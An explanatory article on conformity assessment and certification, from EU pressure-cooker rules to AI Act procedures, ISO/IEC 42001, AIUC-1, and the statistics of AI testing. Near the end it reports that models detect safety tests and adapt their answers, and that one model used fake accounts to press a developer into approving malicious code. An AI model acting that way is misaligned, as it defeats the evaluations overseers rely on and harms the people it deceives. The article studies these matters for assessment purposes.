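# Conformity assessment and certification of AI systems and their training data

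## What conformity assessment and certification are

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements set in advance. Certification is one form of it, in which an outside body checks the thing and states in writing that it passed. Lifts, toys, medical devices and pressure cookers all go through some form of conformity assessment before people in Europe can buy them. Governments and researchers have proposed extending it to AI systems, the models inside them (the trained mathematical core that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a decision), and the data used to train those models.

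### A pressure cooker, from law to recall

A pressure cooker is a sealed pot in which steam raises the pressure and, with it, the boiling point of water. If the cook can remove the lid too early, scalding contents come out. The European Union's pressure equipment law, *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), covers every pressure cooker designed for more than half a bar above atmospheric pressure, however small. Its rule on lids contains no numbers. If a user can open the equipment quickly, the maker must fit a device that prevents opening whenever the pressure or temperature inside presents a risk.

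The number comes from EN 12778, a technical standard that the European standards committee CEN approved in 2002 and the Slovenian standards body SIST (2003) reissued. An automatic lock must hold the lid shut while the pressure inside exceeds 4 kilopascals, about 4 per cent of atmospheric pressure. The lid must not fly off during the opening test, which differs for bayonet, clamp and screw closures. If the user puts the lock's detachable parts back wrongly, the pot must either still open safely or be unable to build up more than 4 kilopascals. Metal grips must not get hotter than 55 °C unless the instructions tell the cook to use protection. A laboratory can check all of these requirements with gauges and thermometers.

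Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but doing so gives them a legal advantage. CEN wrote it at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, products made to it have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the legal requirement as met unless someone shows otherwise. Revising a standard is slow. CEN circulated a draft of a new edition in 2019, which kept the 4-kilopascal limit, and a second draft in 2025, which added requirements for electrically heated cookers. In April 2026 the text, CEN's *prEN 12778*, had not yet reached a final vote.

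Who checks the cooker depends on how dangerous it is. The directive has four hazard categories, and a cooker's category depends largely on its maximum allowable pressure in bar multiplied by its volume in litres. A six-litre cooker built for 1.5 bar comes to 9 bar-litres. Anything up to 50 falls in category I, according to *Guideline B-15* (2016), an official interpretation of the directive published by the French standards body UNM. Manufacturers normally assess their own category I products, with no outside check required. But cooker designs must go through a category III or IV procedure because, according to UNM's *Guideline A-52* (2016), the pressure hazard could be high if the design is inadequate.

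One permitted route is a type examination by a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated. The manufacturer applies to one notified body, declares that it has not applied to any other, and submits drawings, calculations, a risk analysis and test reports. One variant of the procedure also requires a specimen. The notified body examines the file, carries out any tests required by the variant being used, and either issues a certificate valid for ten years or refuses and gives its reasons. Authorities can obtain the results, but the notified body may release its evaluation report to others only if the manufacturer agrees.

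The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product, and puts the CE mark on the pot. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement. A notified body's number follows it only if that body took part in controlling production. UNM notes that the number may not appear if the body examined only the design. A shopper then cannot tell from the mark that an independent body was involved.

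After products go on sale, national market surveillance authorities can still examine them and order a repair, withdrawal or recall. They can act even against a product that complies with the directive if it proves dangerous. In February 2019, an alert on the EU's rapid warning system described a six-litre cooker from the brand Tower as breaching the directive because of inadequate safety devices. Which? reported in *Tower pressure cooker recalled due to burn risk* (2019) that Tower said it had all the EU test certifications and knew of no recall. But in an undated notice in *Product recall and safety notices*, Tower tells owners of four models, including six-litre ones, to stop using them because test results had indicated a risk of burns. Both statements can be true, because a certificate records what an assessor found in the design or specimen it examined, and later tests on cookers from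 the shelf can find something else. A notice from OCPB, Thailand's consumer protection board, announces the recall of a cooker that failed both the directive and EN 12778 because users could open the lid under pressure. It also records that Amazon took down the listing.

The cooker's route is one case of a general EU system, the New Legislative Framework of 2008. Legislators write broad essential requirements, standards bodies supply the detail, and the level of risk determines whether an outside body must check the product. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report by the European standards organisations CEN-CENELEC, lists the procedures, which are lettered A to H. Under module A the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. Under module B a notified body examines the design, and a further module covers production. Under module G the notified body verifies every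 unit, and under module H it assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. The assessors are mostly private. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that one public, non-profit accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors them. The EU built its AI Act of 2024 on the same framework.

### The vocabulary

The international terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the two main global standards organisations maintain.

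| Term | Meaning | For the cooker |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements | Everything from the design file to the declaration |
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | Measuring the pressure at which the lid unlocks |
| Inspection | Examining an object and determining whether it conforms, using professional judgement where requirements are general | Looking over the finished pot for cracks and sharp edges |
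| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | Reviewing the factory's quality system |
| Certification | A third party's statement that the object meets the requirements | The type-examination certificate |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent | A national body's confirmation that the laboratory is fit to test cookers |

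ISO/IEC list products, processes, services, designs, claims, persons, organisations and data as possible objects of conformity assessment, so the idea of certifying a training dataset is at least coherent. The requirement can be detailed or general, as long as someone has stated it. The resulting statement gives assurance but is not, on its own, a contractual or legal guarantee.

Much of the argument about AI concerns who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the maker or provider of the object checks it, either itself or through a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a large customer does when it audits a supplier. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties and call a maker's own statement a "declaration", so by their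 definitions "self-certification" is a contradiction. They also class regulators as second parties, reasoning that regulators represent users' interests. Ordinary usage is looser and also counts a government laboratory as a third party if it neither makes nor buys the product. People mostly use the term this way when they discuss AI.

Certification also differs from licensing. A licence is permission to do something that is illegal without it, such as practising surgery, while a certificate is a finding about a thing. The two are similar when a law forbids selling a product without a certificate, but even then the maker does not ask the state for permission to sell it. If a pressure cooker complies, for example, member states may not block its sale on grounds of pressure risk.

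An impact assessment predicts the effects of a planned system. For example, a welfare office that plans to use software to detect fraud might estimate how many honest claimants the software would flag and how that would harm them. The office may change the plan in response, but it often sets no threshold at which the plan would fail.

Research evaluation measures performance without setting a pass mark. A group that finds a model answers 83 per cent of medical exam questions correctly has carried out a test in the ISO/IEC sense, but it has not assessed conformity, because no required score had been set. If a rule required 80 per cent, the same measurement could be used to decide whether the model conforms.

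### The case for certifying AI

The main argument for extending conformity assessment to AI is that buyers lack information about safety. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot see how often it will miss a tumour, just as a shopper cannot see at what pressure a pressure cooker's lid lock will fail. The developer knows more, or could find out, but it earns more by overstating how safe the system is. An outsider with access to the system and no stake in the sale can test it and tell the buyer the results.

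Suppose the hospital would pay 100 for a safe system and 40 for an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart and believes half of those on offer are safe. It will pay at most the average, 70. At that price, a careful developer who spends 80 on building a safe system loses money and leaves the market, while a careless one who spends 30 makes a profit. Promises do not help, because both developers can make the same ones. A certificate that only safe systems can obtain would let the careful developer charge 100, so it would be worth buying at any fee below 20.

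Real assessors make mistakes, which reduce the gain from certification. If every developer applies, and the assessor passes 95 per cent of safe systems but also 20 per cent of unsafe ones, then about 83 per cent of certified systems are safe (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.20). The hospital would then pay roughly 90 for a certified system. If the assessor passes every system, the hospital learns nothing from the certificate and the price falls back to 70.

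The argument so far supports only a voluntary market in certificates. The case for making assessment compulsory rests more on people who are not party to the sale. A job applicant rejected by a screening program did not choose it, and the employer who did may care more about its price than about its errors. Reputation and lawsuits can also inform buyers without compulsory assessment, but they tend to work after the harm, which makes them a weak safeguard where the harm could be large or hard to reverse.

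### What the case depends on

The argument holds only under certain conditions, which pressure cookers satisfy tolerably well.

Certification requires a stable object. A cooker certificate can last ten years because the design does not change. If the manufacturer changes the design in a way that may affect safety, it must tell the notified body and obtain an addition to the certificate. The notified body must also watch for advances in the state of the art that cast doubt on a design it has approved.

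Tests must be able to measure the criterion. The requirement "No opening while the pressure presents a risk" became testable when engineers set the limit at 4 kilopascals. Software was harder to test even before AI. CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's former rules on medical devices, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively.

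The assessor must be honest and competent. Under the pressure directive, a notified body may not design, make, supply, buy or maintain the equipment it assesses, or do consultancy work that conflicts with its independence. The pay of its top managers and assessment staff may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. But the manufacturer still chooses the body, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

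A compulsory check causes delays if there are too few assessors to do the work in reasonable time. EU legislators have planned for such a shortage in pressure equipment. Under a 2024 amendment, once the EU has activated its emergency procedures, notified bodies must try to handle applications for designated crisis goods first. A member state may then also let specific items onto its market without a notified body's check, provided the maker demonstrates their safety in another way.

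Failing an assessment must also have consequences. In the EU, a notified body that finds a cooker design unsafe must withhold the certificate, and the manufacturer may not lawfully sell the cooker until the procedure is complete. Authorities can also order a recall later and penalise the company. A warning alone is a weaker measure. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told consumers to stop using a Gourmia pressure cooker after reports of burns. The importer and Best Buy, which had sold most of the cookers, refused to agree to a recall that the agency considered acceptable.

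## What is certified: a system, a model or a company's procedures

An AI product has no boundary as obvious as that of a pressure cooker, whose certificate covers one design. For a program that ranks job applicants, an assessor could examine the finished program, the language model inside it, the way the seller runs its projects, or the qualifications of the engineer who tested it. Each of these could earn a certificate for the seller to advertise, but a buyer would learn very different things from one certificate than from another.

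### Systems, models, organisations and people

A certificate for a finished AI system is the kind most like a cooker's certificate. The assessor states that a specific version, used for a specific purpose, met specific requirements. The EU's AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. An assessment of a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs does not show how well it ranks surgeons. The assessment also does not cover what people do with the output. Galisai (2026) argues that AI systems are typically components of larger arrangements of people and technology. A recruiter can do harm with a certified system by rejecting everyone ranked below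 tenth without reading their applications.

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into their own products. A certificate for such a model would have to concern its capabilities or behaviour. It might record that a given version refused 99 per cent of a fixed set of requests for help with making weapons. It would not cover what the model does once someone else adds instructions, tools and data. The AI Act does not require such a certificate. It regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that model developers must provide documentation and a summary of their training data and comply with copyright law, and that developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report incidents.

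A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its work. An auditor who certifies one states that the routines meet a standard and that staff follow them, but not that any particular product works.

People can hold certificates too. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for instance, offers an exam in AI governance. A pass shows that someone knew the material on the day, which is useful to an employer or to a scheme that wants competent testers, but it is no evidence about any system that person later approves. (Assessors could also certify a training dataset, which raises problems of its own.)

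### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists controls, which the organisation must adopt or justify leaving out. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. An outside certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records.

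A vendor can keep its certificate while its hiring tool disadvantages women, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and the auditor does not have to run the tool. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before every release, and a manager's signature if women's CVs reach the shortlist less than 80 per cent as often as men's. One release scores 70 per cent. The manager signs, with a written reason and a plan to fix the problem next quarter. The auditor finds the test, the signature and the plan in order. The procedure might also never mention age, in which case nobody has tested for age bias.

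Such a certificate can still be useful to a buyer who takes many products from one supplier, or one product that changes every week. That buyer may learn more from how the supplier works than from a single test of a version that will soon be replaced.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring, or in products that already need outside safety checks) to have a quality management system, but it also sets requirements for the AI system itself, including its data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses at most the quality management requirement. Even there it gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, indicated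 in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

According to Nannini and colleagues, a deeper mismatch is that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, such as lawsuits or lost customers, while the Act addresses risks to people outside it. This slightly overstates the contrast, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society. But the standard lets them decide how much harm to others is acceptable.

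European standards bodies therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act, and the regulation database Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A company that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but it must still show that its system is accurate enough, which requires other standards. The standards on risk management, datasets, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity were still drafts in early 2026, when Nannini and colleagues reported that the set was due to be finished in late 2026.

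### Assessing one system: the emotion-recognition study

With no harmonised standards available, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, a group in Graz, tried to find out what assessing an actual system involves. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes their use of the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long structured questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection, which assessors answer with documents and measurements.

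Their system came from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's emotions, detected from their face through a webcam. In an earlier attempt, the group had found that the original software, EmoPy, failed several criteria, but nobody was maintaining it and they could not repair it. This time they rebuilt the model from its documentation, assessed the copy, improved it and assessed it again.

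The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with 54 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so by that measure the model looked mediocre but usable. Closer testing showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for equal probabilities. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not show this. The training images also came with no information about age, sex or race, which made a fairness assessment impossible. When the group used another program to estimate these, it found that the faces were disproportionately white.

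For the second version, the researchers added a third image collection, labelled the faces by demographic group, and trained a larger network, with over 300,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 1,700. They also trained it on copies of the pictures altered to imitate poor light, blur and head coverings.

| Measurement | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
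| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (1.39 = equal odds) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy, women and men | Not reported | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not reported | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy, people over 70 | Not reported | 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They cited no outside limit to support either the 60 per cent accuracy floor or their judgement that the gaps by sex and race were acceptable. They also should have questioned the confidence figure of 78.7 per cent more closely. If it is an average over all answers, the model is now overconfident, because its accuracy is 68.2 per cent.

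The group acknowledges that it assessed its own system, without the validation an independent assessor would provide, and that it had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, although others also carried medium risk. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the procedure the Act requires. EN 18286 has since filled part of the gap in standards, but it does not specify how accurate an emotion detector must be. The study's best-supported finding is that running tests exposed a fault that reading the documentation had not.

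The group did not fix the poor result for people over 70 because they could not find more training pictures and older people were not the installation's main audience. They write that in other settings the problem would have to be solved before certification. The same model with the same error rate can therefore pass or fail depending on where it is installed. Ordinary office use would be illegal, because the EU has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

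### Models and agents without a fixed purpose

That dependence on purpose is a problem for products sold to do almost anything. The EU's product rules are designed for a maker who states a use, assesses its risks and can then tell whether a later change departs from that use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a general-purpose chat system has no such baseline for judging changes, because nobody assessed it for a particular use.

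Under the Act, a company that builds a recruiting tool from a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the assessment. CERRE also describes a less clear case, in which an employer gives all its staff a general assistant. People in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. If this makes the employer a provider, thousands of ordinary firms may have to carry out a full conformity assessment, but if it does not, software that influences who gets hired escapes assessment.

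The problem is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions using tools such as email, databases or a web browser. Nannini and colleagues observe that the same design can summarise meeting notes, which triggers only disclosure duties, or screen CVs, which triggers the full high-risk regime. A company that sells a general agent platform can forbid uses such as hiring, credit and healthcare by contract and technical means, or build the platform for the most strictly regulated use it can foresee. CERRE adds that an agent with access to a company's systems might start performing a high-risk task without anyone having decided to use it for that.

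An agent can also change while it is running. It may store memories from one session to the next, or combine its tools in ways its maker never tested. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider who cannot detect such drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did at assessment, and so cannot lawfully sell it for high-risk uses. They propose saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set limit. The AI Office had neither confirmed nor rejected their reading of the law when they wrote. They also concede that no good methods for evaluating agents have yet been published, so their proposal cannot yet be fully carried out.

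### When an update makes a new system

Even a system with a clear purpose changes. Under the AI Act, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" is legally a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that was assessed. However, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

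CERRE tries the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are much less clear:

- using the unchanged tool for every job the retailer advertises;
- retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy between demographic groups;
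- adjusting the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through a settings page;
- replacing the general-purpose model underneath with a newer version.

The words "foresee or plan" allow a provider that described its likely updates in the original assessment to make them later without a new assessment. The Act explicitly includes systems that keep learning after sale, whose changes do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, and CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice.

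American medical-device regulation has a more developed version of the same idea. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, the pass marks for those tests, and how the changes will affect benefits and risks. For a program that looks for tumours in scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least a stated share of tumours. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but it cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

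In the American scheme, a regulator reviews the plan before anyone relies on it. Under the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool assesses its own system and so also judges whether its own plan is good enough. A sound plan for one system also does not protect the systems around it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate. The alarm program has not changed, but it now receives scores unlike those its own maker tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

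CERRE, whose paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. It also suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a major one. Without such a check, a provider could replace a system piece by piece and never need a new assessment.

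### Expiry dates and repeated tests

Certificates also expire, which is a cruder protection against change. A notified body's certificate under the AI Act can last at most five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and four years for the sensitive uses the Act itself lists, compared with ten for the pressure cooker. The provider can apply for renewal, which requires a reassessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter audit every year. A system that changes monthly would go through 48 versions in four years, so an expiry date alone gives little assurance about the version in use.

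AIUC-1, a private scheme for AI agents, uses much shorter intervals. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. The scheme has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as leaked data, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on a software vendor's website, a certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months.

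AIUC-1's annual audit and quarterly testing suit software better than a four-year certificate does, but a buyer still has to check what the certificate covers. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, notes that the scheme does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Its founders defend this combination of roles by saying that AIUC would bear the losses if certified agents failed. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

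### A CV-screening tool whose model changes every month

A hypothetical vendor sells a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool sends each CV to a language model run by another company, which replaces the model with a new version every month. The vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. A laboratory has certified the tool's accuracy with one named version of the model, and the vendor's chief tester has passed an exam in AI governance. The vendor has also signed the declaration of conformity that the AI Act will require for hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that this date is 16 months later than first planned.

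The vendor's original assessment included a plan for the monthly model changes. Before each release, the vendor runs the tool on the same 5,000 test CVs. It adopts the new model only if the shortlist matches the choices of a panel of recruiters at least 85 per cent of the time, and if women's CVs reach the shortlist at least 90 per cent as often as men's. February's model scores 89 and 95 per cent, so the vendor adopts it. April's scores 91 and 86 per cent. It is more accurate overall but worse for women, so under the plan the vendor must keep March's version. In June the model gains the ability to analyse video, and the vendor wants to use it to score recorded interviews.

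| What the vendor holds | February: within the limits | April: outside the limits, if released anyway | June: video scoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Survives | Survives for now, though an auditor may later object that the vendor broke its own procedure | Survives |
| AI Act declaration | Survives, because the vendor planned the change | Needs a new assessment, which the tool would fail unless the vendor could justify a lower limit | Needs a new assessment |
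| Laboratory certificate for a named version | No longer applies | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| AIUC-1 certificate | In force, with the new version untested until the next quarterly test | In force until a test finds the fault | In force only for the functions in the original scope |
| Tester's exam certificate | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The certificates that remain valid in every column of the table give the least information about how the tool treats an applicant. The laboratory's certificate gives the most, but it is out of date within a month. AIUC-1 falls between them. Its tests are run four times a year, while the model goes through twelve versions, so eight versions are replaced without being tested.

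Without a plan, the vendor would have to work out each month whether the latest update affected compliance, even when the update was as harmless as February's. Under a badly written plan, the vendor might compare each version only with the previous one and allow a drop of one point each time. The ratio for women could then fall from 97 per cent to 89 in eight months without a failed test. The vendor therefore has to compare each version with the one it originally assessed.

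All of this assumes that the vendor knows when the model changes and can refuse the new version. CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies in the chain should tell one another about modifications. The Act does require the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The vendor should use that agreement to secure advance notice of each update and the right to keep using an older version while it tests the new one. If the supplier switches off March's model in May, the vendor must find another model that passes or stop selling the tool.

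## What tests can show about an AI system

The CV-screening vendor could decide each month whether to release an update because it had chosen and written down two numbers, 85 and 90 per cent. The AI Act specifies neither, so an assessor working only from the Act must decide what to measure, how many times, and what result is good enough.

### Thresholds, procedures and outcomes

A numerical threshold, such as the pressure cooker's 4 kilopascals, is the easiest criterion to check. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes another from factories that make medical devices such as heart valves and pacemakers. Software has begun to check images of these products for defects, and for high-risk inspections manufacturers typically want 95 per cent confidence that the inspection catches at least 99 per cent of defects. But a threshold covers only the quantity it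 is set for, so software that catches 99 per cent of all defects could still miss every hairline crack if such cracks are rare enough.

A process criterion prescribes what the company must do. Under ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, the factory must set its acceptance criteria in advance and validate inspection software for its intended use, and again after a change. An auditor can confirm this from dated records but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company can keep good records and still make a poor product.

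An outcome criterion names the result that legislators want, in words such as "appropriate" robustness or "acceptable" risk. The AI Act relies heavily on such words. They apply equally well to a tumour detector and an exam grader, and they do not go out of date when new attacks on models appear. But an assessor cannot measure "appropriate" directly and must first turn it into a test with a pass mark. The verdict may then depend as much on the choice of test and pass mark as on the system.

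For the most capable models, even the procedures are unsettled. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, finds that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. The institute hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

### Two disease detectors and one legal word

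Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those it was built for. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their life. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the article gives no metric or threshold. They split the missing detail into which aspect of performance must stay stable and what kind of disturbance the system must withstand.

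Even among simple products, the same overall accuracy could be fine for one and useless for another, because different errors matter in each. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shop that uses cameras to spot shoplifting may accept false alarms in order to catch most thieves.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies to show how much the disturbance matters. Both studies tested programs that look for disease in medical images using the same broad type of neural network. The first program looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested it on deliberately altered images, using six methods of attack at three strengths each. The second program looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested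 it on American ones. Both groups measured how well the program separated diseased from healthy images before and after the disturbance.

An American hospital that wants to buy the tuberculosis program needs to know how it performs on American patients. An assessor using the kidney study's method could find that the program resists every attack and certify it as robust, without learning that it performs badly outside China. An assessor who applied the tuberculosis method to the kidney program could likewise miss its weakness to tampering. Assessors who agreed on the test would still have to decide how large a drop in performance to allow.

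The comparison shows that competent researchers choose different tests, but not that each group chose the right one. Tamponi and colleagues consider tampering a plausible risk in digital pathology, but a laboratory might reasonably worry more about a change of scanner.

The European standards that should fill this gap are late, and Tamponi and colleagues doubted that the planned ones would be specific enough. The Commission's research centre had asked for a few general requirements that would also be prescriptive enough for particular uses, a combination Tamponi and colleagues call hardly feasible. They instead propose general standards that define the terms and sector standards that list the disturbances to test for. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of current methods, to which companies could propose additions.

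Such a list would probably help an assessor remember to test an X-ray program on a new population. It would not determine how many missed tuberculosis cases are acceptable, because that is a judgement about harm and cost. Companies that help fill the repository may also favour tests their own products pass.

### What a clean record proves

An AI system can pass every case in an assessor's test and still have a true failure rate above zero, because a system that fails rarely will often pass a short test by luck.

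If the system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Any higher failure rate would produce no failures in *n* trials less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

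Manufacturers use the same equation in reverse to find how many trials they need. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give it as *n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability). For 95 per cent confidence and 99 per cent reliability, the inspection must be tested on 299 defective items and catch them all. Allowing one miss raises the number of items to 473.

For a general-purpose AI product the numbers become uncomfortable, because people use it so often. The table assumes ten million uses a day.

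| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

So 3,000 clean trials are compatible with up to 10,000 failures every day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the assessor can't conclude that from the test. Whether 10,000 is too many depends on the type of failure. Misspelling names that often might be a nuisance, while giving out instructions for making a weapon that often might be a disaster.

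Testers can run software through 30 million trials, but someone has to judge the results. At one minute per answer, human graders would need 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 working years. An automated grader is faster but also makes mistakes. If it overlooks half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

The assessor must also know how many times the developer ran the test. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer runs the full test 20 times with fresh cases and submits only the best run, the chance of having at least one run without a failure rises to 64 per cent.

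### When test cases differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials that resemble a random sample of real use. AI tests often meet neither condition.

A set of 3,000 questions may consist of 100 situations, each worded in 30 ways. If the wording does not affect whether the system fails, the assessor has in effect run only 100 trials. If the system passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

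Missing cases do more damage, because extra trials do not reveal them. If 2 per cent of real users write in languages that the test leaves out, and the system fails 5 per cent of the time in those languages, then at 10 million uses a day these languages alone produce 10,000 failures a day. The assessor could run 30 million trials in the other languages, find no failures, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that is ten thousand times lower than the real rate.

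Factories that test defect-detection software have few real defects to test it on. Zanon Diaz and colleagues report that good practice is to make 25 to 50 per cent of the validation sample defective, using artificial defects where real ones are unavailable. Testers can then measure how often the software misses a defect, which would take a much larger sample of ordinary production. But if the artificial defects, such as scratches made by a technician, are easier to see than real ones, the test will overstate how well the software works.

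Users can also search for failures. A model might refuse a dangerous request except when it contains one odd string of characters. Ordinary users may never type that string, so a random sample of their requests would show a failure rate close to zero. Once an attacker finds and publishes it, anyone can produce the failure. Assessors therefore also employ testers who try to break the system. These testers can prove that a weakness exists, but if they find none, assessors cannot calculate a failure rate from the effort spent searching.

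Recent models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as OpenAI has acknowledged (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Such a model may behave better for the assessor than for its users, in which case even a perfect sample of test cases gives a misleading result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over this between AISI and Anthropic. In an AISI test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of better training or awareness of the test. The scores fit both explanations, but only better training gives a buyer reason to expect good behaviour in use.

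### What an assessor can learn at each level of access

An assessor who can only send requests to a model and record its answers can show that the model is able to do something, since one success proves it. Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR would have needed more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still concluded that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

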